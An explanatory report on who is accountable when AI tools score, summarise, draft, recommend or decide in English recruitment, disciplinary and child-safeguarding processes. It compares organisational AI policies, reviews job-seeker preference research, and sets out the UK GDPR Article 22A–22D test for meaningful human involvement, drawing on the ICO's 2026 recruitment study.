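# Assigning accountability for AI-assisted decisions in HR, disciplinary and safeguarding processes

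## The decisions, the people who make them and where AI enters

Employers, schools, councils and care organisations make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, whether to dismiss a member of staff, and whether to investigate a family after a report that a child is in danger. Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps to prepare some of these decisions. Older tools are mostly statistical models that compute a score from past records. Newer ones are generative, meaning that they write text on request, and can summarise a case file or draft a letter in seconds. Many organisations accept this help but leave the final decision to a member of staff, and some forbid AI to influence it at all. In either case, someone has to explain the decision to the person it affects, and may know the case mainly through a summary, ranking or draft that software produced.

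The problem comes up in recruitment, staff discipline and safeguarding (protecting children, and adults at risk, from abuse and neglect). The rules and job titles below are England's. Other countries divide the work in much the same way but use different names.

### Five uses of AI

AI can sort or score cases, as when software ranks 300 applications by their fit with a job description. It can summarise, for example by reducing forty pages of witness statements to one for a manager. It can write a first draft, for instance of a social worker's assessment from a recording of a home visit. It can recommend an outcome, such as a final written warning. And it can decide, as when a system rejects every applicant below a cut-off and sends the letters without anyone checking them. The influence of AI rises only roughly in this order. A summary that leaves out the employee's explanation may affect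 a disciplinary hearing more than a suggested sanction, which the manager in charge can at least see and dispute.

A recommendation is any AI output that points towards an outcome for a person, such as a score, a rank, a flag or a proposed finding. A ranked list of applicants is a recommendation even if it doesn't contain the word "reject".

A risk score is a number, computed from past records, that estimates how likely a harmful event or an official intervention is. The meaning of the score depends on which of the two the developers chose to predict. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied a tool in an American county that gave reported children a score from 1 to 20. Its developers used past reports of suspected abuse and neglect to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. They fitted a form of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating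 the probability of a yes-or-no event. They chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own records, although officials have some discretion over it. A high score therefore means that a child's records resemble those of children whom officials later removed, not that the child has been abused.

An override is a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when other available evidence should have led to a different decision. Agreeing with a correct recommendation is therefore not an error. Nor does an override necessarily show good judgement, as Grimon and Mills cite several earlier studies in which people made worse decisions by overriding algorithms.

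### How common the use is

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) cites studies that put the adoption of generative AI in the workplace as high as 80%. That figure covers work in general, not specifically decisions about people. In the American county, child protection staff consulted the risk score in at least 73% of the decisions for which they had it, although they were not required to. This result comes from one trial of one tool, but it suggests that staff will look at a score if one is available.

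The evidence for English schools is more impressionistic. The UK government's *Keeping children safe in education 2026 Government consultation response* (2026) reports that many respondents thought AI was already embedded across education. When asked whether the proposed new wording on AI made it clear enough how to manage its risks, 35% of respondents said yes, 23% said no, and the rest had no view or thought the question did not apply to them. Some called for clearer accountability. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages are weak evidence about schools at large.

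None of these figures measures how often English managers use AI to prepare dismissals, or how often social workers use it to prepare assessments. An organisation that wants to know will have to ask its own staff, and it should ask about ordinary chatbots as well as specialist products. Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 recruiters, 14 of whom discussed ChatGPT, which is not a recruitment product.

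### Recruitment

Recruitment begins when a hiring manager, usually the person who has the vacancy, defines the job and its requirements. A recruiter, who may work in the human resources (HR) department or for an outside agency, then advertises the post or approaches likely candidates. The recruiter or a small panel sifts the applications, comparing each one with the requirements and deciding who goes no further. Interviewers question the remaining candidates, and the hiring manager chooses whom to offer the job. In a school, the offer also depends on background checks, which the school must be able to show it has made.

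For most applicants, the final decision is a rejection at an earlier stage, such as the sift, although organisations tend to think of the offer as "the final decision". A rule that keeps AI out of the choice between the last three candidates does not protect applicants rejected at the sift.

AI can also enter earlier than the sift. Surati and colleagues interviewed recruiters in the United States between September and December 2025. The recruiters generally said that they held final authority, and that AI either made no decisions or did low-level tasks. But they also described using it to define the qualifications for a job, write the scoring guides for interviews and summarise conversations with candidates. The researchers call generative AI an "invisible architect" for this reason. For example, a hiring manager might ask a chatbot for a list of requirements and get one that includes a degree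 the job does not need. If the recruiter then sifts the applications conscientiously, by hand, and turns away everyone without a degree, the chatbot's list has determined the outcome even though no software ranked or rejected anyone.

The study is based on 22 interviews, all with people who already used generative AI in hiring, and it relies on what they remembered and were willing to disclose. It shows one way AI can influence hiring, but it cannot show how often this happens or whether appointments are worse as a result.

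### Discipline

A disciplinary case begins with an allegation, for example that a care worker falsified a medication record. A manager decides whether it needs a formal investigation. If it does, an investigating officer gathers evidence, interviews witnesses and reports on whether there is a case to answer. If there is, a hearing chair, often a more senior manager, hears the employee's side, decides whether the allegation is proved and chooses any sanction, such as a warning or dismissal. If the employee appeals, another manager hears the appeal, preferably one who was not involved earlier. HR staff normally advise throughout, but in most organisations they do not make the decisions.

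Where possible, a fair procedure uses different people as investigating officer and hearing chair, so that two people assess the evidence separately. AI can weaken that safeguard without anyone breaking a rule. If the investigating officer uses an AI tool to summarise the witness statements and the chair reads only the summary, whatever the tool left out is missing from both readings. The chair can still disagree with the report but has not seen the evidence that would support doing so.

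One allegation in a school can set off two processes at once. If a pupil says that a supply teacher hit her, the school has a safeguarding matter and the teacher's agency has a disciplinary one. The UK government explains that, under the revised national guidance, the school remains responsible for gathering the facts and for the safeguarding process, while the agency leads on any disciplinary action. The agency may therefore rely on a record it did not compile, and it needs to know whether AI helped write that record.

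### Safeguarding

Safeguarding involves more people than the other two processes, and its rules about who decides are more explicit. Two sets of statutory guidance matter most for children. The UK government's *Keeping children safe in education* (2015), whose current edition took effect on 1 September 2026, covers schools and colleges. *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* (2026) covers all the agencies involved, which must comply with it unless exceptional circumstances arise. Adults at risk are covered separately by the Care Act 2014, under which the council makes enquiries and decides what should follow.

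A teacher who notices bruises on a child would normally report the concern to the school's designated safeguarding lead. *The Role of the Designated Safeguarding Lead*, an annex to the 2023 edition of the schools guidance, describes the lead as a senior member of the leadership team who takes lead responsibility for child protection and has the status and authority to do so. The lead considers whether to refer the child to the council's children's social care department. Anyone else with a concern can also make a referral.

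The council then has one working day to choose its response. Under *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* that choice belongs to a practice supervisor or manager with a social work qualification, who determines, among other things, whether the child

- needs immediate protection;
- is "in need" and should have an assessment under section 17 of the Children Act 1989;
- may be suffering significant harm, or be likely to, so that the council must consider enquiries under section 47 of the same Act.

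Americans call this stage screening. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, a team of about five workers, led by at least one supervisor, screened cases and sent an investigator in roughly 30% of them. The risk score was available only at this stage.

A lead practitioner, often a social worker, carries out the assessment, and a supervisor or manager approves it. The assessment should take no more than 45 working days from the referral. If the evidence gives reasonable cause to suspect significant harm, the council discusses the case with at least the police and health services and decides whether to open a section 47 enquiry. A social worker leads that enquiry and is responsible for deciding how to proceed afterwards. If the enquiry confirms the concern, a child protection conference follows. This is a meeting of family members and professionals to judge whether the child is at risk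 of significant harm and agree the outline of a plan. Its chair must have no line management responsibility for the child's case. If the council thinks the plan cannot keep the child safe, it can apply for a court order, and a judge or magistrates decide whether to grant it.

These arrangements are changing. The UK government's *Families first partnership programme guide year 2* describes teams of experts from different agencies who lead child protection decisions together while remaining with their own employers. As more people handle a case, each relies more on what the previous person wrote, so summaries and drafts have more influence.

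All five uses of AI can occur in all three processes. The table gives a possible example of each, with the stage at which it would arise. Many organisations prohibit some of these practices, particularly those in the last row.

| Use | Recruitment | Discipline | Safeguarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort or score | Sift: ranks applications against the job description | Allegation: flags unusual expense claims | Screening: scores the chance of a later removal from home |
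| Summarise | Interview: condenses a recorded conversation | Investigation: condenses emails and witness statements | Referral: condenses a family's earlier records |
| Draft | Job design: writes the list of requirements | Investigation: writes a first version of the report | Assessment: writes up a home visit |
| Recommend | Offer: names the strongest candidate | Sanction: proposes a final written warning | Assessment: proposes closing the case |
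| Decide | Sift: rejects everyone below a cut-off | Sanction: shuts a driver out of a delivery app | Screening: closes low-scoring referrals unread |

### Doing the work, answering for it and being liable for it

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, have it examined and bear the consequences if it was wrong. The accountable person need not have done all the work. Under the schools guidance, for example, governors must ensure that somebody checks the filters on the school's internet connection. When respondents worried about the burden, the UK government clarified that governors need not carry out the checks themselves. In a council, the Director of Children's Services is a key point of professional accountability for work that hundreds of other people may do, and the chair of a child protection conference is accountable to the director.

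Software can do much of the work, but it cannot be held accountable, because it has no job or professional registration to lose and cannot be called before an appeal panel to justify what it produced. An organisation therefore needs a named decision-maker, a member of staff who takes the particular decision and must be able to explain and defend it. It also needs a system owner, who answers for choosing, testing and monitoring the tool. These will often be different people, and keeping the roles separate is fairer to staff. Many of the recruiters who spoke to Surati and colleagues had little say in whether to use AI, and described instructions from senior management and pressure to work faster. A recruiter can reasonably answer for rejecting an applicant, but it is harder to see why they should also answer for the purchase of a faulty ranking tool.

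Legal liability is a separate matter. The organisation is usually the one that must pay compensation or put things right. An employee brings an unfair dismissal claim against the employer, and the manager who chaired the hearing has to explain the decision as a witness. Under data protection law, it also matters whether a human was meaningfully involved. Buying the tool from an outside supplier is unlikely to change much of this. The UK government states that a school's safeguarding responsibility "cannot be transferred", even where a third party employs the staff. That statement is about agency staff and contractors, but a school would struggle to argue that software is different.

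Accountability is harder to assign when a decision is shared. No single person decides at a child protection conference, and a dozen people may each have relied on the same AI summary. *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* partly addresses this. It says the lead practitioner must record what the conference decides and see that action follows, and each area's protocol should set out who holds which decision-making responsibilities. Those protocols would be a good place to name whoever must check an AI summary against the original records before the conference relies on it.

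## Choosing what to prohibit: final decisions, recommendations or any influence

An organisation must decide what its AI tools may not do before it can tell managers what they are accountable for. Nearly every written policy contains the principle that AI should support human judgement, not replace it, but the detailed rules vary much more. One employer lets recruiters work from a ranked list of applicants, while another doesn't let software assess applications at all.

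### Three strengths of prohibition

The policies fall into three groups, according to how much they leave to the software.

| Strength | A permitted use | A forbidden use |
|---|---|---|
| No solely automated decision | Software proposes which applicants to reject, and a recruiter reviews each proposal and can change it | Software rejects everyone below a cut-off and sends the emails |
| AI may advise, but a person decides | A hearing chair who has read the evidence and heard the employee considers a sanction that AI suggested | A hearing chair adopts a finding that AI proposed, after reading only the AI summary |
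| AI may not recommend or influence the outcome | AI drafts a notice reminding staff how to report a concern | AI condenses a child's earlier records for the person deciding what to do about a referral |

The weakest rule is in the *Internal AI Use Policy* (2025) of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Under the policy, staff should use AI for solely automated decisions only if these have no legal or similarly significant effect on anyone. Staff who think they may need to automate a decision with such an effect must consult the ICO's guidance and, if necessary, its lawyers. A separate clause calls for human review of AI outputs, although an internal board can waive this, for example where the impact is low. Neither clause prohibits a tool from recommending an outcome.

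Tunbridge Wells Borough Council's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* starts from a similar position. AI must not "solely determine" which customers have access to services, and the council promises an appeal against any automated or AI-informed decision. The council can keep that promise only if staff record where AI informed a decision. The policy also sets a stricter rule, forbidding AI to replace human judgement wherever "ethical, legal, or professional discretion is required". An officer with a discretionary case could work quite differently depending on which clause they followed.

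The word "solely" also appears in a template for American employers, AAIM Employers' Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance, Responsible Use, and Employment Decision-Making*. The template goes further than that word suggests by requiring a qualified person to evaluate the relevant information before any decision on hiring, promotion, dismissal, discipline, pay or performance. It also protects applicants whom a tool has "ranked out of consideration". If a recruiter reads only the top 30 of 300 ranked applications, the ranking has rejected the other 270 applicants, even though no software sent a rejection.

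Employers in Britain can no longer rely on the law for the weakest rule, a ban on AI making final decisions. According to Brightmine's *Artificial intelligence*, an HR guidance page, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed restrictions on automated decision-making from 5 February 2026, although employers must still have safeguards. An employer that wants a firm ban should therefore write one into its own policy.

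The middle rule is the most common. Salutem Care and Education's *Responsible and Ethical AI Use Policy* (2025) describes it as "co-pilot, not autopilot". AI may inform a safeguarding or HR decision only after a qualified professional has reviewed the output, and colleagues must record where AI contributed. The University of Illinois System requires its job advertisements to state that AI may help to review candidates but that a person will make every employment decision.

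Other organisations state the rule in one sentence. St Anne's Brown Edge, a Staffordshire school, reserves final judgements for humans, particularly judgements that affect people. The Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in schools* bars AI from making decisions on behalf of teachers or schools. In slides for Middlesbrough Council, Zipfell (2026) explains that officers, managers and elected members always remain responsible for final decisions. These rules establish who decides but not what that person must read first. Salutem's rule is more useful here because it adds that staff cannot rely solely on AI summaries for safeguarding or HR content.

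The strongest wording is in the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) of John Taylor Multi Academy Trust, an academy trust (a charity that runs several state schools). Its staff must never "Allow AI content to influence safeguarding decisions" or use AI to generate any content about a safeguarding case. For hiring, the trust bars only autonomous decisions, such as AI shortlisting. A panel could apparently still use AI to summarise an application, with the right authorisation.

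The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Guidelines for candidate use of AI in recruitment processes* prohibit any use of AI to assess, screen or rank applications, though the department may use it to draft job advertisements. The wider public service is more permissive. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Principles for agency use of AI in recruitment* (2026) cover the use of AI to assess candidates through written applications, interviews and work samples.

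An organisation can restrict some uses of AI more strictly than others, as the academy trust's policy shows. The University of Minnesota grades HR uses by risk. It always requires human review, and for medium- and high-risk work staff must also document how they reviewed and approved the result. This is sensible, but the grades need to be assigned carefully. Minnesota counts writing interview questions as low risk, whereas the recruiters who spoke to Surati and colleagues said AI had shaped their hiring through interview scoring guides and job requirements.

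### Why keep the decision with a person

Some restrictions are meant to protect confidentiality and have little to do with who should decide. The *AI Policy* (2026) of the Ethical Standards Commissioner, who investigates complaints about councillors in Scotland, bars staff from asking a chatbot to confirm that swearing in the council chamber breaches the code of conduct. The stated reason is that the tool might reveal the Commissioner's thinking to other users. A secure tool would remove that reason, so an organisation that also objects to AI advice on findings should state that objection separately.

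The main argument for reserving decisions to people is that software cannot be held accountable. Someone who loses a job, or whose children come under investigation, should be able to question the decision-maker, put their side to someone who might be persuaded, and expect consequences for a careless or dishonest decision.

The claim that nobody can question software is the weakest part of this argument. A chatbot can answer questions at any hour and read a ten-page statement from an employee. But when someone asks a model why it recommended dismissal, it generates new text that may not describe what produced the recommendation. Managers also give self-serving accounts of their reasons, though an appeal panel can test those accounts against notes, witnesses and earlier decisions. A technician can test software in a way nobody can test a manager, by rerunning it without the employee's explanation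 and seeing whether the result changes.

Personal consequences for the decision-maker are harder to replace. A manager who will have to defend a finding in person has a reason to read all the evidence before the hearing. Having to pay compensation for an unlawful dismissal gives the employer a reason to buy better software, but it does much less to make anyone read the evidence that carefully.

This is a good argument for having a person decide, but not for banning AI advice. A hearing chair who consulted an AI recommendation can still explain the decision, listen to the employee and face discipline for carelessness. The argument does rule out advice that the chair cannot explain. Salutem Care and Education tells staff to avoid tools that give no sources or explanations. The AAIM Employers' Association clause forbids employees to shift responsibility to an AI tool. Without a rule like Salutem's,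 employees under that clause would have to answer for something they could not examine.

Salutem's other reason is that AI lacks empathy and moral reasoning. That claim may become outdated as software improves, but the accountability argument does not depend on it.

A further reason is that an organisation must be able to explain its decisions. *Use of AI in recruitment* (2025), the NSW Office of the Public Service Commissioner's guidance for public employers in New South Wales, says that candidates should be able to understand the reasons for a decision, and that the agency should be able to identify who made it, under what authority and how. A rank of 212 out of 300 doesn't give a candidate a reason, and neither does a panel's note that someone "wasn't the right fit". Software that rejects applicants for a nursing post because they hold no nursing registration easily meets the first requirement,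 because the reason is exact. These requirements count against both opaque tools and vague panels, so they cannot justify a ban on all automation.

Errors and bias also spread further when they come from software. A prejudiced manager harms the people that manager deals with, but a faulty tool can repeat the same error for every applicant, including applicants to other employers that bought it. Global Government Forum's *Australia issues myth-busting guidance on AI recruitment in government* reports the guidance's example of a tool that might treat coughing as a sign of suitability because every successful candidate in the recorded interviews it was trained on happened to cough. The NSW Office of the Public Service Commissioner warns that video interview tools may draw inferences from skin colour, facial hair or head coverings.

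However, repetition makes a fault easier to find if somebody looks at the results in bulk. A recruiter who checks one recommendation at a time probably won't notice that a tool marks down people with career breaks, but an analyst comparing 2,000 results might. So the risk of repeated errors is a stronger reason to have the system owner test the tool than to have a person approve each decision.

### Whether people want a human to decide

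The remaining reason is that people prefer a human decision-maker. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested this with 1,919 American job seekers from the online panel Prolific. Each person saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by.

The systems differed in six features, which the researchers varied at random:

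- who decided: AI alone, a human choosing among applicants who had passed an AI screen, or a human with AI suggestions;
- the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, which was 10%, 20% or 30%;
- whether applicants received a meaningful explanation;
- whether they could ask for a human evaluation from the start;
- whether a human would review a rejection again;
- whether the system had an independent bias audit.

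This design is called a conjoint experiment. Because the features vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one changes people's choices, averaged over the others.

| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| From AI deciding alone to AI suggesting and a human deciding | 28.7 |
| From 30% wrongful rejections to 10% | 28.5 |
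| From AI deciding alone to AI screening and a human then deciding | 25.7 |
| Adding human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Adding a human evaluation from the start, on request | 12.9 |
| Adding a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Adding an independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Respondents had to choose one system from each pair, so the average chance of being chosen was 50%. The estimates imply that the chance was about 32% for systems in which AI decided alone and about 61% for systems in which AI made a suggestion and a human decided.

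Wang and colleagues also found that people did not value these protections more when the system made more mistakes, as they would if they wanted the protections only to catch mistakes. Having a human involved added 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20% and 23.9 points at 30%. The drop at 30% depends on the statistical model, so it deserves little weight. The effects of re-review, the human option and the audit also changed little, with any change within a five-point limit the researchers had set in advance. The researchers consider these results consistent with people valuing fair procedure partly for its own sake, but acknowledge that respondents may have doubted whether an appeal would work in a system that made many errors.

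The experiment's results strongly favour a ban on AI deciding alone. They only slightly support limiting AI to suggestions, since respondents preferred that to AI screening by three points, even though under screening no human sees the applicants whom the AI removes. Because every system in the experiment used AI, the results offer no direct evidence for excluding it altogether. The feature closest to excluding AI was the right to request a human evaluation from the start, which respondents valued less than half as much as having a human decide.

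The choices were also hypothetical, and human review in them cost nothing and caused no delay. The respondents were not a representative sample of job seekers, let alone of parents under investigation or employees facing dismissal. They cared about accuracy too. Cutting wrongful rejections by 20 per 100 qualified applicants changed their choices about as much as putting a human in charge.

### The possible cost in accuracy

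People often decide badly. Two managers may impose different sanctions for the same misconduct, and a recruiter may read the 280th application less carefully than the eighth. If a tool would do better, a ban harms some of the people it is meant to protect. Human review does not necessarily improve decisions. Wang and colleagues cite research in which reviewers deferred to the recommendation they were meant to check, and other research in which human intervention made automated decisions less accurate. The trial by Grimon and Mills suggests that children benefited when screening staff could see a risk score.

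That trial is evidence against only the strongest ban. Staff in the county still made the decisions, so a rule that lets AI advise would preserve whatever benefit the score brings. The finding that reviewers can reduce accuracy is a bigger problem, because it counts against any rule that requires a person to review the tool's output before it takes effect.

How much a tool's accuracy matters when choosing what to prohibit depends on whether anyone can measure it for the decision at hand. An employer can check whether the people a tool rated highly did the job well, but it never learns how the people it rejected would have done. In a misconduct case, later events may show whether the employee falsified a record, but they will rarely show whether a final written warning was the right sanction. In child protection, a score may accurately predict which children will be removed from home and still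 miss abuse that officials never discovered.

Refusing even to look at a tool's advice needs a strong justification if testing against the right outcome has shown that the tool helps. Without such testing, the claim that a ban will reduce accuracy is a guess. Organisations can also make human decisions more consistent in other ways, such as using a written scoring guide or a second reader, without handing over the decision.

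### Why a ban on influence is hard to apply

Under the New South Wales guidance, agencies should not use AI to filter out applications or make other decisions about candidates. But they may use it to pick out key themes from candidates' responses or interviewers' notes, if they protect privacy and check for bias. Suppose a candidate describes how she redesigned a complaints process, and the tool lists her themes as "teamwork" and "customer service". A panel working from those themes may give her a lower score, so the AI could affect the result without filtering out or recommending anyone.

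For much the same reason, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Guidance for AI Use in HR-related Work* (2024) discourages AI summaries in HR matters, warning that they may oversimplify complex human factors and lead to biased or unfair decisions. It tells hosts to turn off summaries for HR meetings but allows staff to use a transcript if someone vets it before sharing it.

Taken literally, a ban on any influence would cover almost any use of AI. It would include the search tool that determines which emails an investigator reads first, and the job advertisement that DEWR lets AI draft, since the wording affects who applies. Managers also cannot forget an AI summary they have read, or reliably report how much it swayed them.

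The best approach is to ban particular inputs and outputs, because an organisation can check those. John Taylor Multi Academy Trust does this alongside a broader clause. Its staff must not enter safeguarding data into AI tools or use them to produce content about a case. An IT team can check an approved tool's records for such use, but no record shows what influenced a designated safeguarding lead. Victoria's ban on generative AI in child protection work also restricts the tools themselves.

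Even a clear ban can fail if nobody checks the software's settings. The AAIM Employers' Association template warns that recruitment software may rank or filter applicants by default. It tells employers to ask the supplier in writing whether the product scores, ranks, filters, advances or rejects applicants, and to find out which of these features are active. They should then disable automatic rejection or put a documented human review before it.

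Staff may also hide their use of AI. A manager with forty pages of statements to read by morning may be tempted to paste them into a chatbot, then keep quiet for fear of discipline. The hearing chair may then receive an AI summary without knowing it. Under the AAIM template, staff are asked to report unapproved use, and managing the risk takes priority over penalising honest disclosure. That seems the better approach for a first lapse, since the organisation needs to know which cases to check again.

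### Questions to answer before choosing

For hiring, discipline and safeguarding, these arguments favour the middle rule as a starting point: AI may advise, but a person decides. The case for a stricter rule is best where nobody has tested the tool, or where reading the original evidence is itself part of the protection, as it is in a misconduct hearing. An organisation should answer these questions before it settles on a rule:

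- Which decisions does the rule cover? The list should include rejections at the sift and decisions to take no action on a concern, because these also end a case.
- Could the named decision-maker justify the outcome from the evidence alone? If they would have to cite the AI's score or summary, the tool has done more than advise.
- Will that person have time to read the original material? If not, a rule that a person decides will turn into approval of whatever the software produced.
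- Has anyone tested the tool against the outcome that matters? If a test shows a benefit, that is a reason to allow advice. If there has been no test, the organisation should run one before staff rely on the tool in live cases.
- How much delay would a stricter rule cause, and who would bear it? A council has one working day to choose its response to a referral, so a ban on AI summaries may require more staff.
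- How would the organisation discover a breach? It needs to know which AI features its existing software contains and whether it can see how staff use them.
- Does the rule treat both sides fairly? Salutem Care and Education lets staff use AI to summarise and draft documents but forbids employees to generate a grievance with it. An employee who struggles to write formal English might reasonably ask why.

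## Meeting the legal test for a human decision

Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the main law on the use of personal information, whether a person or software made a decision depends on what somebody did with the software's output in that particular case. The law can therefore treat a decision as made by software even if the organisation's policy says "a person decides". A job title or a supplier's description of its product as "decision support" does not settle the question either.

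A decision about a person is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, even if a human takes part in the process. Human involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, discretion and competence to change the decision before it takes effect. People subject to significant solely automated decisions have extra rights, and organisations are often prohibited from basing such decisions on sensitive information such as health records. These rules do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement, but the rest of data protection law, equality law and employment law still applies.

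### From a prohibition to safeguards

Article 22 of the UK GDPR used to prohibit significant decisions made solely by automated means unless they were necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. On 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines the decisions covered, 22B keeps a prohibition for sensitive information, 22C lists the safeguards, and 22D lets ministers adjust the rules. The ICO's 2026 study of hiring software describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. For example, an employer may now automate a rejection on the basis of its own legitimate interests, if it has weighed them against the applicant's.

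Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, points out that the old prohibition gave organisations a reason to build human review into their systems, since that took them outside Article 22. The change removes that reason for most information. An organisation can now let software decide, with a person available for anyone who complains.

In *The Data Use and Access Bill*, a briefing for the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, delli Santi (2025) argued that Parliament should instead extend the rights in Article 22 to partly automated decisions. An applicant could then have challenged a rejection without showing how little attention the recruiter had paid, which may decide a dispute under the current law.

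The legal test may also change. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, specifying that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. The regulator's interpretation is also unfinished. The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). On 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is also due, under regulations that, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026), came into force on 12 May. Until the final guidance and code are published, the draft is the best guide to how the regulator will interpret the law, but a court could interpret the law differently.

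### Whether there is a decision at all

Some automatic results do not count as decisions. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of the draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what happens next or engage someone's rights. Software that only applies a rule a person has already set does not reach such a conclusion. If a shop chooses which payment cards to accept and its system refuses the rest, the shop made the decision.

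Recruiters have an equivalent called a "kill question". For example, an application form asks whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and the software rejects anyone who answers no. The ICO's *Key findings*, part of the hiring study, does not count this as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate.

The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves some applicants with less protection than they might expect. Someone who ticks the wrong box has no right under Article 22C to have a person review the decision. The same is true of an applicant who lacks a required degree when a chatbot added that requirement. Equality law may still help if the requirement unjustifiably puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

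How the software gets the answer also matters. Reading a yes/no box requires no analysis, but a program that infers from a CV whether the applicant has a suitable qualification is evaluating the person. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, a draft that predates the new law, treats AI software that removes people who miss the minimum criteria as making solely automated decisions. In its example, the software is 99.9% accurate and handles 20,000 applications, so it might wrongly remove 20 suitable people. An employer that relies on the kill-question exception should therefore check that its product takes the answer from a yes/no box rather than inferring it from a document.

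### Whether the decision is significant

The special rules cover only decisions with a legal effect or a "similarly significant" one. Refusing a public benefit or imposing a fine has a legal effect. To judge whether an effect is similarly significant, the ICO looks at consequences for matters such as income, employment, education, health and access to essential services. Its examples include recruitment without meaningful human involvement, and software that sets a factory worker's pay for each shift based on predicted productivity.

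Rejecting an applicant or dismissing an employee will therefore almost always qualify. Closing a referral about a child very probably will too, since that can determine whether the family gets any help. The effect depends on the person, and a decision that is trivial for most adults may be significant for a child. If an organisation makes many similar decisions and cannot reliably tell which people they will seriously affect, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to all the decisions.

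### Whether the human involvement is meaningful

Most disputes are likely to be about this. Under the ICO's draft, the person involved should

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

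The person should meet these criteria for every decision. Checking one application in twenty is useful quality control, but it leaves the other nineteen without human involvement. Choosing the software's settings does not count as human involvement in a decision, because it happens before anyone applies. Typing in the data does not count either if the software then decides.

Older ICO guidance, quoted by Shoosmiths, places human review after the automated decision, whereas the new draft places it before the decision applies to the person. The two are compatible if the reviewer acts after the software produces its result and before anyone sends the decision letter. The draft also recommends keeping a record of how the reviewer was involved. Without one, a manager who thought carefully about the decision may be unable to prove it a year later.

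Under Article 22A, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal information to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as reliability or performance at work. Fit scores for applicants and risk scores for children are profiles. The ICO is concerned that reviewers find complex profiles hard to explain or dispute. A manager can check a clocking-in record against the employee's account of the morning, but would find it much harder to check a score of 41 for "resilience".

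In the draft's disciplinary example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement, but the example assumes that the manager really reviewed the data. A manager who issued a warning for every flag, without asking why anyone was late, would struggle to show that they had considered the relevant factors.

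The same doubt arises if a hearing chair reads only an AI summary and adopts the tool's proposed finding. The employee could plausibly argue that software made the decision.

Shoosmiths describes an Austrian ruling in which several controls counted against a finding that decisions were solely automated. The organisation trained its advisers to make independent assessments, had staff routinely scrutinise results, kept records and discussed outcomes with the people concerned. It also moderated decisions and gave people a right to an independent review. These controls span the whole process, which suggests that one manager's assurance that "I always look at it properly" will carry limited weight.

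### What employers told the regulator

Many employers appear to fail the legal test for a human decision without knowing it. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, draws on evidence gathered from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO looked through web searches and case studies on suppliers' websites for employers that seemed likely to use automated recruitment tools, and contacted 37. It met 16 online and corresponded with the other 21. Some demonstrated their software, and the ICO reviewed documents such as privacy notices and risk assessments.

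Most of the employers thought that their tools only supported decisions. The ICO concluded that 16 employers (43% of those contacted) were probably making solely automated decisions, and all 16 have agreed to act on its recommendations. This percentage is weak evidence about employers in general, because the ICO sought out likely cases. The study was voluntary, not an audit, and did not examine whether any applicant had been harmed.

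The misunderstanding usually arose from how managers used scores. Employers told the ICO that a person was deciding, because hiring managers reviewed the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. But the ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. Although the manager clicks the button to reject the red candidates, the ICO classes those rejections as solely automated.

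One vacancy can therefore produce both kinds of decision. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* follows a tool that gives each candidate a fit score:

| What happens to the candidate | Who decided, in the ICO's view |
|---|---|
| The score is below the pass mark, and the tool emails a rejection | The software |
| The score is above the pass mark but not among the highest, and a manager rejects the candidate without considering the application | The software |
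| The candidate has a face-to-face interview, and a manager appoints or rejects them on that basis | The manager |

Most employers would be wrong about the candidate in the middle row. The result would be different if a recruiter went through every candidate's score, profile and answers, weighed them with other material such as CVs, and then decided whom to reject.

The legal test for a human decision is hard to meet when applications arrive in bulk. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles and has everyone who meets the basic requirements take a personality assessment. Even at five minutes each, reading 10,000 applications would take more than 800 hours. Employers buy automated hiring tools to avoid that work, and the ICO found the conflict between efficiency and human involvement most noticeable when employers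 were rejecting people.

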